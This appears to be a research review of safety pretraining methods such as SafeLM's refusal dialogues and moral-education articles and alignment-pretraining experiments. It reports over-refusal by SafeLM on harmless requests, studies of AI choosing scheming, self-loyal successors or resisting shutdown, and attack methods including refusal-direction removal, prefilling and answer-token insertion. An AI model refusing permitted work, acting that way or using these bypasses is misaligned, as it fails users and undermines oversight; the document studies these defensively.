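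Other research suggests that the gains may come from the teaching format of the rewritten text rather than from its safety content. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* found that rewriting web text in structured teaching formats worked better than simple paraphrase. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German model for mobile phones, whose developers had an 8-billion-parameter model rewrite text of low educational value as textbooks, children's textbooks or blogs. Models trained only on the rewritten text did about as well as those trained on text that was better to begin with.

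SafeWeb also turns web pages into lessons, so some of its benefit may come from tidier prose. Maini and colleagues could have tested this by training another model on the same pages rewritten as ordinary lessons that don't explain the harm, but they did not run this comparison. Tidier prose may also explain some of the difference in attack success rate, which was 33.6% with rewritten pages and 38.8% with raw text.

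### One small model's errors and voice

Two studies give some support to using a small model to write so much text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* found that, for most prompts, using a writing model with more than a billion parameters brought almost no benefit. *BeyondWeb* (2025) found that a model's general ability did not predict how useful its rewrites would be. But both studies judged rewritten text by how well models trained on it performed, and a model can perform well even when its training text contains many small errors.

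Direct fact-checking gives less favourable results. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B, the model also used for SafeWeb, to rewrite hospital notes. They then broke a sample of the notes into separate facts and compared the two versions. About 90% of the facts in the rewritten notes were supported by the originals, but only 59% of the original facts were kept. For notes longer than 2,000 words, only 31% were kept.

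Rewriting in chunks of about 150 words raised the share of surviving facts to 79% but left more of the statements without support. The choice of model also mattered. Mistral 7B, a model of similar size, kept 81% of the facts when rewriting whole notes, and 97% of its statements had support.

Ordinary web pages are probably easier to rewrite accurately than hospital notes, which are full of shorthand. But SafeWeb's prompts also require the model to invent speakers and add explanations, which gives it more chances to introduce an error. Maini and colleagues report no similar fact-check of SafeWeb.

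Models that rewrite text can invent details, like the trees in the Duluth example. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) checked 501 rewritten medical texts and found that the writing model could make up a fluent clinical story when the source contained little information. The model also turned cautious statements into confident ones and, in one case, reversed the meaning of a prescribing guideline. Errors can be more common when a model writes new documents instead of rewriting existing ones. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a judge model found factual errors in 15.1% of such documents in one synthetic corpus and 8.7% in a larger one, but fewer in real documents.

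Developers can train a writing model to stay closer to its source. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) did this using reinforcement learning, with rewards for good writing, faithfulness to the original and usefulness to the model being pretrained. For plain rewording, the faithfulness reward required a similar meaning, the same structure and a length of no more than 1.25 times the original. Those limits would not suit SafeWeb, because its rewrites are meant to add an explanation. When the writing model changed a text's format, however, Yu and Xiong instead used a small judge model to check whether the result was faithful to the source. A similar judge for SafeWeb could allow moral commentary and reject invented facts.

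Using a single writing model also reduces variety. *Recycling the Web* (2025) counted different word pairs and found that original web text was more varied than every kind of synthetic text it tested, though rewritten pages came close when the amount of text was equal. SafeLM's training text still includes a great deal of original writing, which limits the problem overall. But in the mixes compared above, the original text comes from score-0 pages, so Llama wrote most of the training text about crime, prejudice or war, and the seven formats add only limited variety.

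Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*, used Llama-3.1-8B to simplify about 2 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, which nearly halved the number of different words. They simplified one paragraph at a time because the model tended to summarise longer documents instead. They then trained models of 28 million to 500 million parameters on either the original or the simplified text.

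After fine-tuning, models trained on simpler text and models trained on the original text did about equally well on language-understanding tasks. Without fine-tuning, the models trained on simpler text were usually worse at questions that required world knowledge. At 500 million parameters, they scored 34.0% on ARC-Easy, compared with 41.0% for those trained on the original. They did slightly better on one test of grammar.

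SafeLM shows no such drop on ARC-Easy, probably because only part of its training text is in simple language. The risk is narrower and harder to detect with a general test. A model that learned about lynching mainly from conversations written for 12-year-olds may be of little help to an adult who wants to understand how a mob formed or why the courts convicted no one of murder.

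## Refusal dialogues: what is refused, and how

Maini and colleagues consider pages that score 4 or 5 too toxic for careful rewording, so they use a language model to turn each one into a short dialogue that ends in a refusal. They call this collection RefuseWeb and mix it into the pretraining text. SafeLM learns from the dialogues by predicting the next token, as it does with any other text.

SafeLM is therefore also trained to write the harmful requests. In post-training, developers often exclude the user's message from the training loss, as Li and colleagues do, so the model learns to write only the answer. The difference probably matters little, because a request for stolen passwords, for example, doesn't include the passwords themselves.

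### Which requests the dialogues refuse

The safety score determines which pages become refusal dialogues. The writing model then generates a request based on the page's problematic content. Its prompt lists eight areas: harassment and discrimination, malware and hacking, physical harm, economic harm, fraud and deception, disinformation, sexual and adult content, and privacy.

The prompt doesn't define these areas or give any borderline cases. This leaves a lot to the writing model, because the score applies to the page, and one page can lead to very different requests. From a page that promotes a conspiracy theory, the model could write a request for a fake news story, which an assistant should decline, or a request to explain what believers think, which an assistant could reasonably answer. The prompt requires a refusal in both cases. It also doesn't let the writing model skip a page, so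 a harmless page that the scorers wrongly rate 4 still produces a refusal dialogue.

### How the speaker declines

A separate set of instructions covers the manner of the refusal. The speaker who declines must:

- acknowledge the request without judging the person
- state clearly that they cannot help
- explain briefly why the request is a problem
- suggest a constructive alternative, if there is a suitable one
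- stay respectful throughout

Suppose a page scores 4 because it explains how to secretly read a partner's messages. In the dialogue, Dana asks Marcus, who manages the computers at her office, how to get into her boyfriend's phone while he is asleep. Marcus replies, "It sounds as if something is worrying you. I can't help you get into his phone, because his messages are private and he hasn't agreed to let you read them. I could help you work out how to talk to him about it."

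Dana's request falls under privacy. Marcus responds to her worry without calling her jealous, refuses in plain words, gives his reason and offers something else.

The prompt calls the speakers User and Assistant and does not ask for names like Dana and Marcus. If every refusal comes from a speaker called Assistant, the model might learn to associate refusing with that label more than with harmful requests. It might then comply when a developer or an attacker uses a different label. Varying the speakers' names and roles could reduce that risk.

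Labels and descriptions in the prompt strongly affect whether base models refuse, according to *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, and the discussion below it. Pythia-12B, an open base model, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt contained only the labels User and Assistant. It refused all of them when the prompt opened with a sentence about a helpful, detailed and polite assistant, though many of these refusals were of poor quality. One commenter suggested that a base model would portray a "henchman" as having far fewer scruples.

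### Why an early refusal might last

Maini and colleagues add refusal dialogues to the pretraining data so that harmful requests do not appear there mainly with harmful answers, and so that the model keeps refusing after later training. The dialogues lowered the attack success rate from 33.6% to 25.1% after fine-tuning on school mathematics.

Post-training seems to build on refusals the model has already learned, which is one argument for starting early. *Base LLMs refuse too* describes a test of three base models on 100 harmful instructions. The base models refused 48% of them on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. The test counted only answers that began with a common refusal phrase, so it may have missed some refusals.

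The same experiments looked for a "refusal direction" inside each model. To find it, the researchers took the model's average internal activations on 32 harmful instructions and subtracted the average on 32 harmless ones. Adding this direction to the base models' activations made them refuse more than 88% of harmful requests. The researchers could also remove it from an activation vector *c*, where *r* is the refusal direction scaled to length 1:

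c′ = c − (c · r) r

In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, refusal directions taken from the chat models also worked in the base models. This suggests that post-training strengthened an existing mechanism. If so, better refusals in the pretraining text would give post-training a better starting point.

The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, learned from ordinary web text without such help and refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were often blunt, and some included claims that it did not understand or was unable to help. One explanation in the discussion is that the web contains many sentences like "Sorry, I can't help with that. I don't know how to". A model that learns to refuse from such sentences may learn little about harm. RefuseWeb adds a reason to every refusal, which could teach the model to connect refusing with harm instead of ignorance.

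The amount of refusal training may matter too. According to locuslab's Hugging Face model page, *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*, refusal training continues throughout the model's 600-billion-token pretraining. Post-training is much shorter. If fine-tuned models tend to return to their pretraining behaviour, as some research suggests, SafeLM would return to behaviour learned from text that already includes refusals.

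The evidence from base models is limited, because refusals by Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 may come partly from measures or text that resemble safety pretraining. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data for safety, and the web text used to train both models may include refusals written by ChatGPT. This would not explain LLaMA 1's refusals, since its training data predates ChatGPT, but the refusal direction transferred less well in that model.

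Refusals learned in pretraining can also be easy to remove. Taking the refusal direction out of the base versions of Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 almost eliminated their refusals. Anyone who can download a model's weights can do this. This attack differs from fine-tuning, and neither model had trained on anything like RefuseWeb, but the result is a reason to doubt that learning refusals early is enough to make them hard to remove.

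RefuseWeb also has no examples of a speaker who starts to help with a harmful request and then stops, because the second speaker declines straight away. Such examples matter for prefilling, an attack in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. Qi and colleagues trained models on examples of this kind, and similar dialogues could be added to the pretraining text without changing the rest of the recipe.

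### Refusing too much

Over-refusal was already a known problem when Maini and colleagues built SafeLM. Meta's earlier model, Llama-2-chat, refused so many requests that it became less useful. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) think the most likely cause was too many refusals in its post-training data. They also cite Bianchi and colleagues, who found that adding refusals to training data did not make a model less helpful overall but could lead it to decline innocent requests.

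Maini and colleagues tested whether safety pretraining made models less helpful, using 300 prompts from PHTest, a set of harmless requests about subjects that sound harmful or controversial. They used GPT-4o-mini to sort the answers into helpful compliance, unhelpful compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. An answer that only offered an alternative counted as a full refusal, even if it was polite. They found no loss of helpfulness.

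A test of this size could easily miss a modest increase in wrongful refusals. If two models each wrongly refuse about 10% of 300 prompts, chance alone can produce a gap of almost five percentage points. The judge had a separate label for answers in which the harmfulness tag appeared, so those answers count as neither compliance nor refusal, even though a user would not get the help they asked for.

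Li and colleagues found more over-refusal when they tested the released SafeLM model on ordinary requests. They took 300 prompts from AlpacaEval, a general test of how well models follow instructions, and used the SafeLM team's judging prompt with a newer judge, GPT-5.4-mini. The table also includes IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, such as those about format. The ordinary model's pretraining text, FineWeb-Edu, had already been filtered for quality and safety, and Li and colleagues added no further safety measures to it. The model did have safety post-training.

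| Measure | Ordinary model | SafeLM | Model with safety verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness on AlpacaEval | 93.67% | 88.66% | 96.00% |
| Answers preferred to a reference model's | 23.33% | 38% | 22.33% |
| IFEval, strict scoring | 27.36% | 13.12% | 28.10% |

The five-point gap in helpfulness between SafeLM and the ordinary model amounts to 15 answers, slightly more than chance would usually produce. Two of SafeLM's mistaken refusals were odd. A user planning a trip to Japan asked for an itinerary in a Shakespearean style, with no commas. SafeLM refused because this was "not a culturally appropriate or historically accurate way to plan a trip". Another user asked for an advertisement for a comfortable diaper, in the data format JSON. SafeLM refused to help promote products, especially products for children, and offered general advice on diaper care instead.

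The diaper reply follows almost all of RefuseWeb's instructions on how to refuse. It is polite and clear, gives a reason and suggests an alternative. But the request isn't in any of the eight areas of harm. SafeLM seems to have learned how to refuse better than when to refuse. Neither request sounds dangerous, so a test like PHTest might not reveal this kind of mistake.

Over-refusal is probably not the only reason for SafeLM's low IFEval score, which Li and colleagues attribute to severe over-refusal. For refusals alone to lower the score from 27.36% to 13.12%, SafeLM would have to refuse about half of the requests it could otherwise have completed. On AlpacaEval, only about 11% of its answers failed the helpfulness test, and the judge preferred SafeLM's answers to the reference answers more often than it did the ordinary model's.

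The models also had different post-training, and the Tulu3 data used for the other two may teach a model to follow formatting instructions better than SafeLM's data does. SafeLM had six times as much pretraining text, and it combined refusal dialogues with rewritten pages and moral-education text. The comparison is good evidence that the released SafeLM refuses some harmless requests, but it doesn't show how many of those refusals come from RefuseWeb. Starting the measures earlier in pretraining does not seem to make the problem worse, since Sam and colleagues found no increase in over-refusal.

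### Teaching a model when to say yes

RefuseWeb may contribute to over-refusal because all of its conversations end in refusal. It has no matching dialogues in which someone asks a similar but harmless question and gets an answer. Pretraining and post-training include many helpful answers, but these are not designed to show the boundary between harmful and harmless requests.

Jain and colleagues tested the value of such examples in post-training, using Llama-3 8B and the CoCoNot dataset, which covers several reasons to decline, including safety, missing information and requests that treat the model as a person. It has about 10,000 refusals and 1,000 "contrast" examples, which resemble the refused requests but should be answered. The last column below shows how often each model wrongly refused the 379 contrast questions in the test set.

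| Training data | Unsafe requests refused | Similar harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| General conversations only | 55.2% | 1.3% |
| Plus refusals | 99.2% | 31.8% |
| Plus refusals and contrast examples | 99.2% | 18.2% |
| The same, with a refusal token | 99.5% | 13.3% |

Adding only one contrast example for every ten refusal examples cut wrongful refusals by more than 40% without lowering the refusal rate for unsafe requests.

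In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to decline questions about events it could not know about. Without contrast examples, it began to refuse about 15% of ordinary trivia questions, up from almost none. When they added one answerable question about dated events for every refusal, the increase disappeared. As few as 200 refusal examples were enough to affect unrelated questions.

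These experiments used a larger model and a different stage of training, so the numbers may not carry over to SafeLM. Still, they suggest an easy addition to RefuseWeb. For each page, the writing model could produce one request that should be refused and a similar one that should be answered. For example, Dana might ask Marcus how to keep other people from reading her own messages, and he would explain how to set a passcode.

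### Refusals with an adjustable threshold

The refusal token in the table's last row also lets a developer change how readily a finished model refuses. In training, Jain and colleagues put one special token before every refusal and another before every ordinary answer. The model learns to choose between the tokens before it writes anything else. A developer can then set a threshold *T* between 0 and 1, so that the model starts with the refusal token whenever:

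probability of the refusal token > T

If the model gives the token a probability of 0.3, it will usually refuse when *T* is 0.1 and answer when *T* is 0.5. Changing *T* requires no further training, but with RefuseWeb, a developer who wants fewer refusals has to change the training data or correct the model afterwards.

Setting a single threshold to 0.1 made the model refuse every unsafe request in the test, but wrongful refusals rose from 13.3% to 22.8%. Separate tokens for each type of refusal worked better. When the researchers lowered the threshold for only two types, the refusal rate for one of them rose from 85.6% to 93.6%, while wrongful refusals rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. A developer could use the same method to make a model stricter about malware without making it stricter about medical questions.

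The token does not fully determine what follows. Of 323 responses that began with the token for an ordinary answer, the judge counted 46 as refusals. An obvious attack is to insert the answer token at the start of the model's reply. A company that runs a closed service can block users from doing this, but the developer of an open model cannot.

### Partial answers

Refusal tokens change how often a model refuses, but the model still either answers or declines. OpenAI's "safe completions" add a third option, in which the model gives general information and leaves out the dangerous details. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which OpenAI used to train GPT-5.

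Refusals that depend on a user's apparent intention are unreliable because users can easily disguise what they intend. For example, OpenAI's earlier model o3, which was trained to either comply or refuse, was given two versions of a technical question about igniting fireworks material from a distance. Both versions asked for the same information, but one sounded slightly more suspicious. o3 answered one in full and refused the other.

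For safe completions, the model first trains on examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a limited answer with no operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards each response according to its content:

reward = helpfulness × safety

The helpfulness and safety scores both run from 0 to 1. A detailed but clearly dangerous answer might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so its reward is 0.1. A safe overview that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets a reward of 0.6. Useful alternatives count as helpfulness, so a refusal that offers them can get a higher reward than a bare one.

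Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, the model trained to give safe completions was safer on requests that could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. The two models were similarly safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious requests, except that the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity.

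On malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of this gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score and adds points for safety advice and alternatives, which the training also rewards. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's safety policy, provide a better check. They compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour and rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%; the rest were ties.

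RefuseWeb teaches something close to OpenAI's third kind of response, a refusal with a reason and an alternative. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method with a similar aim, which keeps a model's refusals but steers their wording towards explanations and constructive suggestions. SafeLM's recipe treats web pages in a graded way, but RefuseWeb's dialogues do not show limited answers, in which the speaker answers part of a request and holds back the rest.

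OpenAI's policy, for example, allows a broad overview of common car theft methods, which could help an owner protect a car, but not instructions for stealing one. A page with detailed references to car theft would probably score 4 under SafeLM's rubric and become a refusal. The writing model could instead write a dialogue in which the second speaker describes the common methods in general terms and declines to explain how to carry them out. Maini and colleagues did not test dialogues like this. A model as small as SafeLM might struggle to learn how much detail to give, since Yuan and colleagues found that safe completions worked especially well with stronger models.

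## Moral-education text and other curated moral datasets

In a refusal dialogue, someone declines a harmful request and explains why in a sentence or two. SafeLM's moral-education text expands these explanations into articles. Before SafeLM, researchers had collected moral judgements for language models mostly as short labelled examples for testing or fine-tuning finished models.

### Judgements with labels

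Paid workers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote most of the ETHICS dataset, which has more than 130,000 short scenarios about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and everyday morality. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) includes several entries. In one, the model has to judge whether it was clearly wrong for a person to feed expired meat to a neighbour's dog. In another, it has to judge whether not being in the mood is a reasonable excuse for not preparing for a meeting. The dataset excludes scenarios on which the workers disagreed too much, so it contains few hard cases.

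Social Chemistry 101 is a dataset of "rules of thumb" about everyday life. An entry might pair the action "reading a roommate's diary" with the judgement "it's wrong", an estimate of how many people would agree, and the moral concerns involved. These concerns come from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The Moral Stories dataset pairs a social norm with a short situation and two endings, one in which the character follows the norm and one in which the character breaks it.

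ETHICS was built as a test. Other researchers later combined material from all three datasets into the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million judgements that they describe as a "textbook" of everyday ethics for AI. They present the collection as a record of what the participants thought, not as a standard of right and wrong.

*A Unified Moral-Value Dataset for Instruction Tuning* (Zeng and Mai, July 2026) describes a newer collection, also for post-training, that merges ETHICS, Social Chemistry 101 and the multilingual dataset UniMoral into 421,662 samples. ETHICS sorts its labels by ethical theory and Social Chemistry 101 by moral foundation, so Zeng and Mai trained classifiers to fill in the missing labels. The classifier for ethical theories did well, with an F1 of 0.91. The one for moral foundations predicted the exact rating only 54% of the time, but was within one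 point on a five-level scale 96% of the time.

Zeng and Mai then turned the samples into instructions and responses and fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on different mixtures of moral and general data. They tested whether the actions the models chose matched the values they had endorsed. The F1 score was 0.8485 with no moral data, 0.8521 with 10% moral data, and 0.8378 with 70%. With one training run per mixture, differences this small are no evidence of a benefit. The test also measures consistency more than good values, so a model that rejected honesty and then chose to lie would score well.

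Labels like these give a model a verdict with little or no explanation. A model can learn that feeding expired meat to a dog is wrong without learning that the meat might make the dog ill, so it may not get better at judging cases that look different but could cause the same harm.

### From a refusal to an article

Maini and colleagues made the Moral Education set by having Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrite each dialogue in RefuseWeb, their collection of refusals, as a paragraph or short article. They told the model to keep the ethical message of the refusal but focus on the principle instead of the exchange, and to write in the third person, with headings, in the style of an educational website or ethics blog.

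An article based on the earlier example, in which Marcus declines to help Dana get into her boyfriend's phone, might read:

> **Privacy between partners**
>
> Being in a relationship with someone does not include permission to read their private messages. A person who is worried about the relationship may be tempted to look through their partner's phone, but doing so in secret takes away the partner's choice about what to share. It is better to raise the worry directly, perhaps after planning what to say.

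The article keeps Marcus's reason and his alternative but drops Dana, Marcus, the request and the refusal. Maini and colleagues had already replaced "User" and "Assistant" in RefuseWeb with personal names or roles such as student and teacher when they prepared the text for training, but the articles have no speakers.

Moral-education text is meant to extend the ethical principles beyond conversation. Maini and colleagues point out that people learn about ethics from blogs, articles and educational websites as well as from being told no. In the abstract of the conference version, they describe the aim as teaching a model to refuse, along with "the moral reasoning behind it".

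Moral-education articles also give a base model examples of how to continue a text responsibly. Users often give such a model the opening of a text rather than a request it could refuse. If the model's only lessons about spying on a partner come from dialogues, it has seen few examples of how a responsible article on the subject would continue.

Llama wrote each article from the dialogue, without the original web page, so a fact from the page could reach the article only if the dialogue included it. This weakens Maini and colleagues' argument that the set avoids the gaps in knowledge that deleting harmful pages would leave. A second weakness is that most of the reasoning has to come from Llama, because the instructions for RefuseWeb call for only a brief explanation.

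A harmless page wrongly scored 4 can also end up as an article explaining why something harmless is wrong. The articles contain many prohibitions and few exceptions because the set, like RefuseWeb, has no matching examples of similar conduct that is acceptable, such as parents checking a young child's phone with the child's knowledge.

### Rules or reasons

When Maini and colleagues added the Moral Education set, the attack success rate after fine-tuning on school mathematics fell from 25.1% to 20.0%. They describe the addition as a move "from rule-following to reasoning" and suggest that the model begins to internalise principles.

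A lower attack success rate (ASR) doesn't show that the model refuses for the reasons given in the articles. The judge counts only harmful answers, so a model that refuses based on who would be hurt scores the same as one that refuses whenever a prompt contains the word "password". The articles also add disapproving text about harmful subjects to the training data, which alone might make the model more cautious, regardless of the reasons they give.

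Maini and colleagues added one kind of data after another, which did not separate these explanations. To do so, they could have trained one comparison model on the same amount of additional refusal dialogues in place of the articles. They could have trained another on articles about the same subjects that condemned the conduct without explaining why, or gave reasons that belonged to a different subject. If the ASR fell just as far with mismatched reasons, the reasons would not explain the drop.

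Pairs of similar requests would be a more direct test. Suppose Dana's boyfriend is driving and asks her to unlock his phone and read him a message. Her request to Marcus for help would use many of the same words as before, but her boyfriend has now agreed, so the reason for refusing is gone. A model that learned why privacy matters should help, while one that learned to avoid the topic would probably refuse. Researchers could also remove every article about one kind of harm, such as fraud, and see whether the model applies what it learned about honesty from the other articles to that harm.

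The released SafeLM gives some reason for doubt, because it refused to write a Shakespearean travel itinerary and gave a reason unrelated to any harm. One odd answer is weak evidence, though, and the moral-education text may not have caused it.

The model's size also matters. SafeLM's version with moral-education text solved fewer than 5% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, so it was poor at multi-step reasoning. It may instead have learned to associate more kinds of conduct with disapproval. That could still be useful, since broader associations would stop more attacks than narrow ones. They would be less reliable than reasoning when a case is unfamiliar or two principles conflict.

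### Moral distinctions in ordinary base models

The case for moral-education text also depends on what a model learns without it. Ordinary web text is full of praise, blame and apologies, and two studies from 2026 found that base models learn moral distinctions from it.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, examined seven base models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, along with their post-trained versions. They looked for a direction inside each model for each of the five moral foundations, using much the same method by which other researchers found the refusal direction. For care, they compared scenarios about care with scenarios about other things. With the direction *v* scaled to length 1, they could then measure how strongly the activations *h* for any new text pointed that way:

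score = v · h

Yu and colleagues tested this on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation. In every base model, and for all five foundations, the scores separated the relevant posts from the comparison posts. In the weakest cases, though, a randomly chosen relevant post outscored a comparison post only a little over 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They measured each case at the layer where the separation was greatest, which somewhat inflates the results.

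These directions already existed before post-training, which changed them and sometimes made them less clear. It made posts about care easier to separate in Llama-3.1-8B, but made posts about all five foundations harder to separate in Qwen2.5-7B. Yu and colleagues also added the directions to the models' activations while the models answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to how much of the direction was added. So the models use these distinctions when they answer moral questions, though agreeing with a statement about care is very different from refusing to help someone commit a crime.

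Alizadeh and colleagues tested whether base models could make moral judgements without learning from human labels. They used Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which starts by giving random labels to a few examples. It then repeatedly proposes a label for another example, or a new label for an old one, and usually keeps the change if the whole set becomes more coherent. A set is coherent if the model can predict each label from all the others and the labels do not contradict each other, for instance by rating A better than B and B better than A.

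They applied ICM to 2,024 judgements from the Norm Bank and 4,096 examples from ETHICS, using four open models. On the Norm Bank, ICM labels matched the human ones at least 81% of the time for every model. Llama-3.1-8B did barely better than chance when the researchers asked it directly. On everyday morality in ETHICS, its accuracy rose from 65% with direct questions to 86% with ICM, and Mistral-7B's rose from 67% to 96%.

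Both models did worse on utilitarian questions, in which they had to choose the more pleasant of two outcomes. ICM raised their accuracy to only about 60%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

These results suggest that the models had learned a good deal about how people judge one another but did not reliably use it when asked. Some of the accuracy could come from memorization, because ETHICS had been public for years and its examples and labels may have been in the pretraining text. Memorization is a less likely explanation for the Reddit results, since Yu and colleagues measured activations rather than asking the models for labels.

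If ordinary pretraining already teaches a model to tell cruelty from kindness, moral-education text probably does not have to teach that difference. It might instead teach the model to act on it. This would fit the findings of Guo and colleagues, whose fine-tuned models still recognised harm but no longer connected it with refusing. But third-person articles seem poorly suited to repairing that connection, because they include neither the requests nor the refusals that the model has to link.

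Even so, SafeLM might learn more from the articles than these other models would. The models that Yu and colleagues and Alizadeh and colleagues studied had at least 7 billion parameters, more than four times as many as SafeLM, and were trained on broad collections of web text. The mixture to which Maini and colleagues added the articles included web pages in their original wording only if they scored 0 for harm. This filter would exclude many of the arguments and insults from which a model might otherwise learn what people object to. Some of the benefit of moral-education text could therefore come from replacing moral material that the filter removed. To test this, researchers would have to add the articles to unfiltered text, without the other measures.

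### Text about well-behaved AI systems

Besides moral-education articles about how people should act, pretraining data can include text written about how AI systems act. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea that a model learns from its pretraining text how AI assistants behave, then behaves that way when acting as one. Much of what people write about AI describes machines that lie, seek power or resist being switched off, so a model might learn that AI assistants behave this way and do the same.

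The team began with 4,174 questions about situations where an AI system could misbehave. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the new system faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the designing AI's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions based on texts about AI safety, and each has one aligned and one misaligned answer. The misaligned answer always offers the AI some advantage, such as more resources or protection from being shut down.

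For 2,671 of the questions, other language models wrote thousands of documents about AI systems in similar situations. These include news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts, science fiction and film summaries. In one set, the AI takes the aligned action, with an explanation of why it avoided the alternative, and in the opposite set it misbehaves. The team had no documents written for the remaining 1,503 questions, which come from textbooks, so they could check whether any effect went beyond the situations in the documents.

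They pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens, including a final stage of higher-quality text called midtraining. One model was trained on unaltered text, and a second on text from which the team had removed most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on unaltered text plus synthetic documents about either aligned or misaligned AI systems, which made up about 1% of the total. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned answer.

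| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to the textbook questions, while the bad examples had a small effect that did not carry over. Every question has two answers, so a model with no clear tendency would be wrong about half the time, which is close to the 45% and 51% in the first column. The experiment is better evidence that good examples teach a model to choose well than that ordinary web text teaches it to choose badly, although removing discussion of AI did lower the rate of wrong answers.

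The contrast also suggests that a model gains more from reading about an AI that considers a bad option and rejects it than from not reading about such options. Tice and colleagues compare this with SafeLM, whose developers also found that removing harmful text helped less than adding text that dealt with it responsibly.

All four models then went through the same post-training, with about 2.15 million example conversations followed by preference optimisation. When a system prompt told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model pretrained on unaltered text chose the misaligned answer 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained with text about aligned AI systems. Post-training did not lower the second model's overall rate, which rose slightly. Tice and colleagues think post-training did not help because its safety examples dealt mainly with harmful user requests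 and not with deception or power-seeking by the AI.

The model pretrained on text about misaligned AI behaved better after post-training than the one pretrained on unaltered text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour made that behaviour easier for post-training to target. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* reports similar findings for toxic text. The result also means that a document's effect on a base model does not reliably predict its effect on the finished model.

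Developers may not need to add these documents from the start of training. When the team added 500 million tokens of them in the last 1% of training, the post-trained model chose the misaligned answer 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model that saw about ten times as much of this text throughout pretraining.

Tice and colleagues describe the loss in general ability as minor, at 2 to 4 percentage points on average. Results on individual tests varied more. The table shows scores after post-training, in per cent, for models given text about aligned AI systems at different points in training.

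| Test | Unaltered text | Documents throughout | Documents in midtraining | Documents in the last 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 53 | 51 | 47 | 47 |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 85 | 74 | 83 | 83 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 35 | 30 | 37 | 36 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 66 | 55 | 58 | 63 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 62 | 62 | 62 | 61 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 11 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
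| CUTE (spelling and characters) | 33 | 31 | 32 | 32 |
| **Average** | **49** | **45** | **47** | **47** |

A loss of 11 points on both ARC-Easy and PIQA is sizable for a change to 1% of the text, and adding the documents late lowered the MMLU score by 6 points. Some of this may be chance. Each run took about 20,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, too much for the team to repeat runs and measure how much scores vary. The team also notes that earlier developers had tuned the original text to do well on several of these tests, so almost any addition might lower the scores.

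The experiment's main weakness is its test of behaviour. Choosing between two written answers is much easier than behaving well over a long task, and the same model wrote both sets of questions. A model might learn to recognise the answer that sounds like a responsible AI. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the test measures a tendency, not what a model would do with tools and time. They also report that their documents did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in general.

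The experiment also had a different target from SafeLM's. A jailbreak test measures whether a model helps a user do something harmful, while Tice and colleagues measured whether the model itself would choose to do things like deceive its developers or avoid being shut down. A model could do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, an honest model might still explain to anyone who asked how to pick a lock. The fall from 45% to 9% is therefore weak evidence of how easily someone could jailbreak the model. The experiment does add to the case for SafeLM, with evidence that a small amount of explanatory text in pretraining can shape a model's choices and that the effect can survive post-training.

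Unlike SafeLM's articles, the documents also show an AI system making a choice. This may matter because it gives a model playing an AI assistant an example to follow. With a SafeLM article about privacy, the model would first have to work out that an assistant shouldn't help people do what the article says is wrong.

### Moral reflections from an assistant

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii, Singhal and colleagues (2026) wrote a charter for an imaginary assistant and had a language model add that assistant's moral reflections to 10% of the pretraining documents. Each reflection was at most 128 tokens long and was meant to explain what was wrong with the text, if anything. The reflections made up about a tenth of the text in those documents, or about 1% of all the pretraining text. The synthetic documents of Tice and colleagues made up a similar share.

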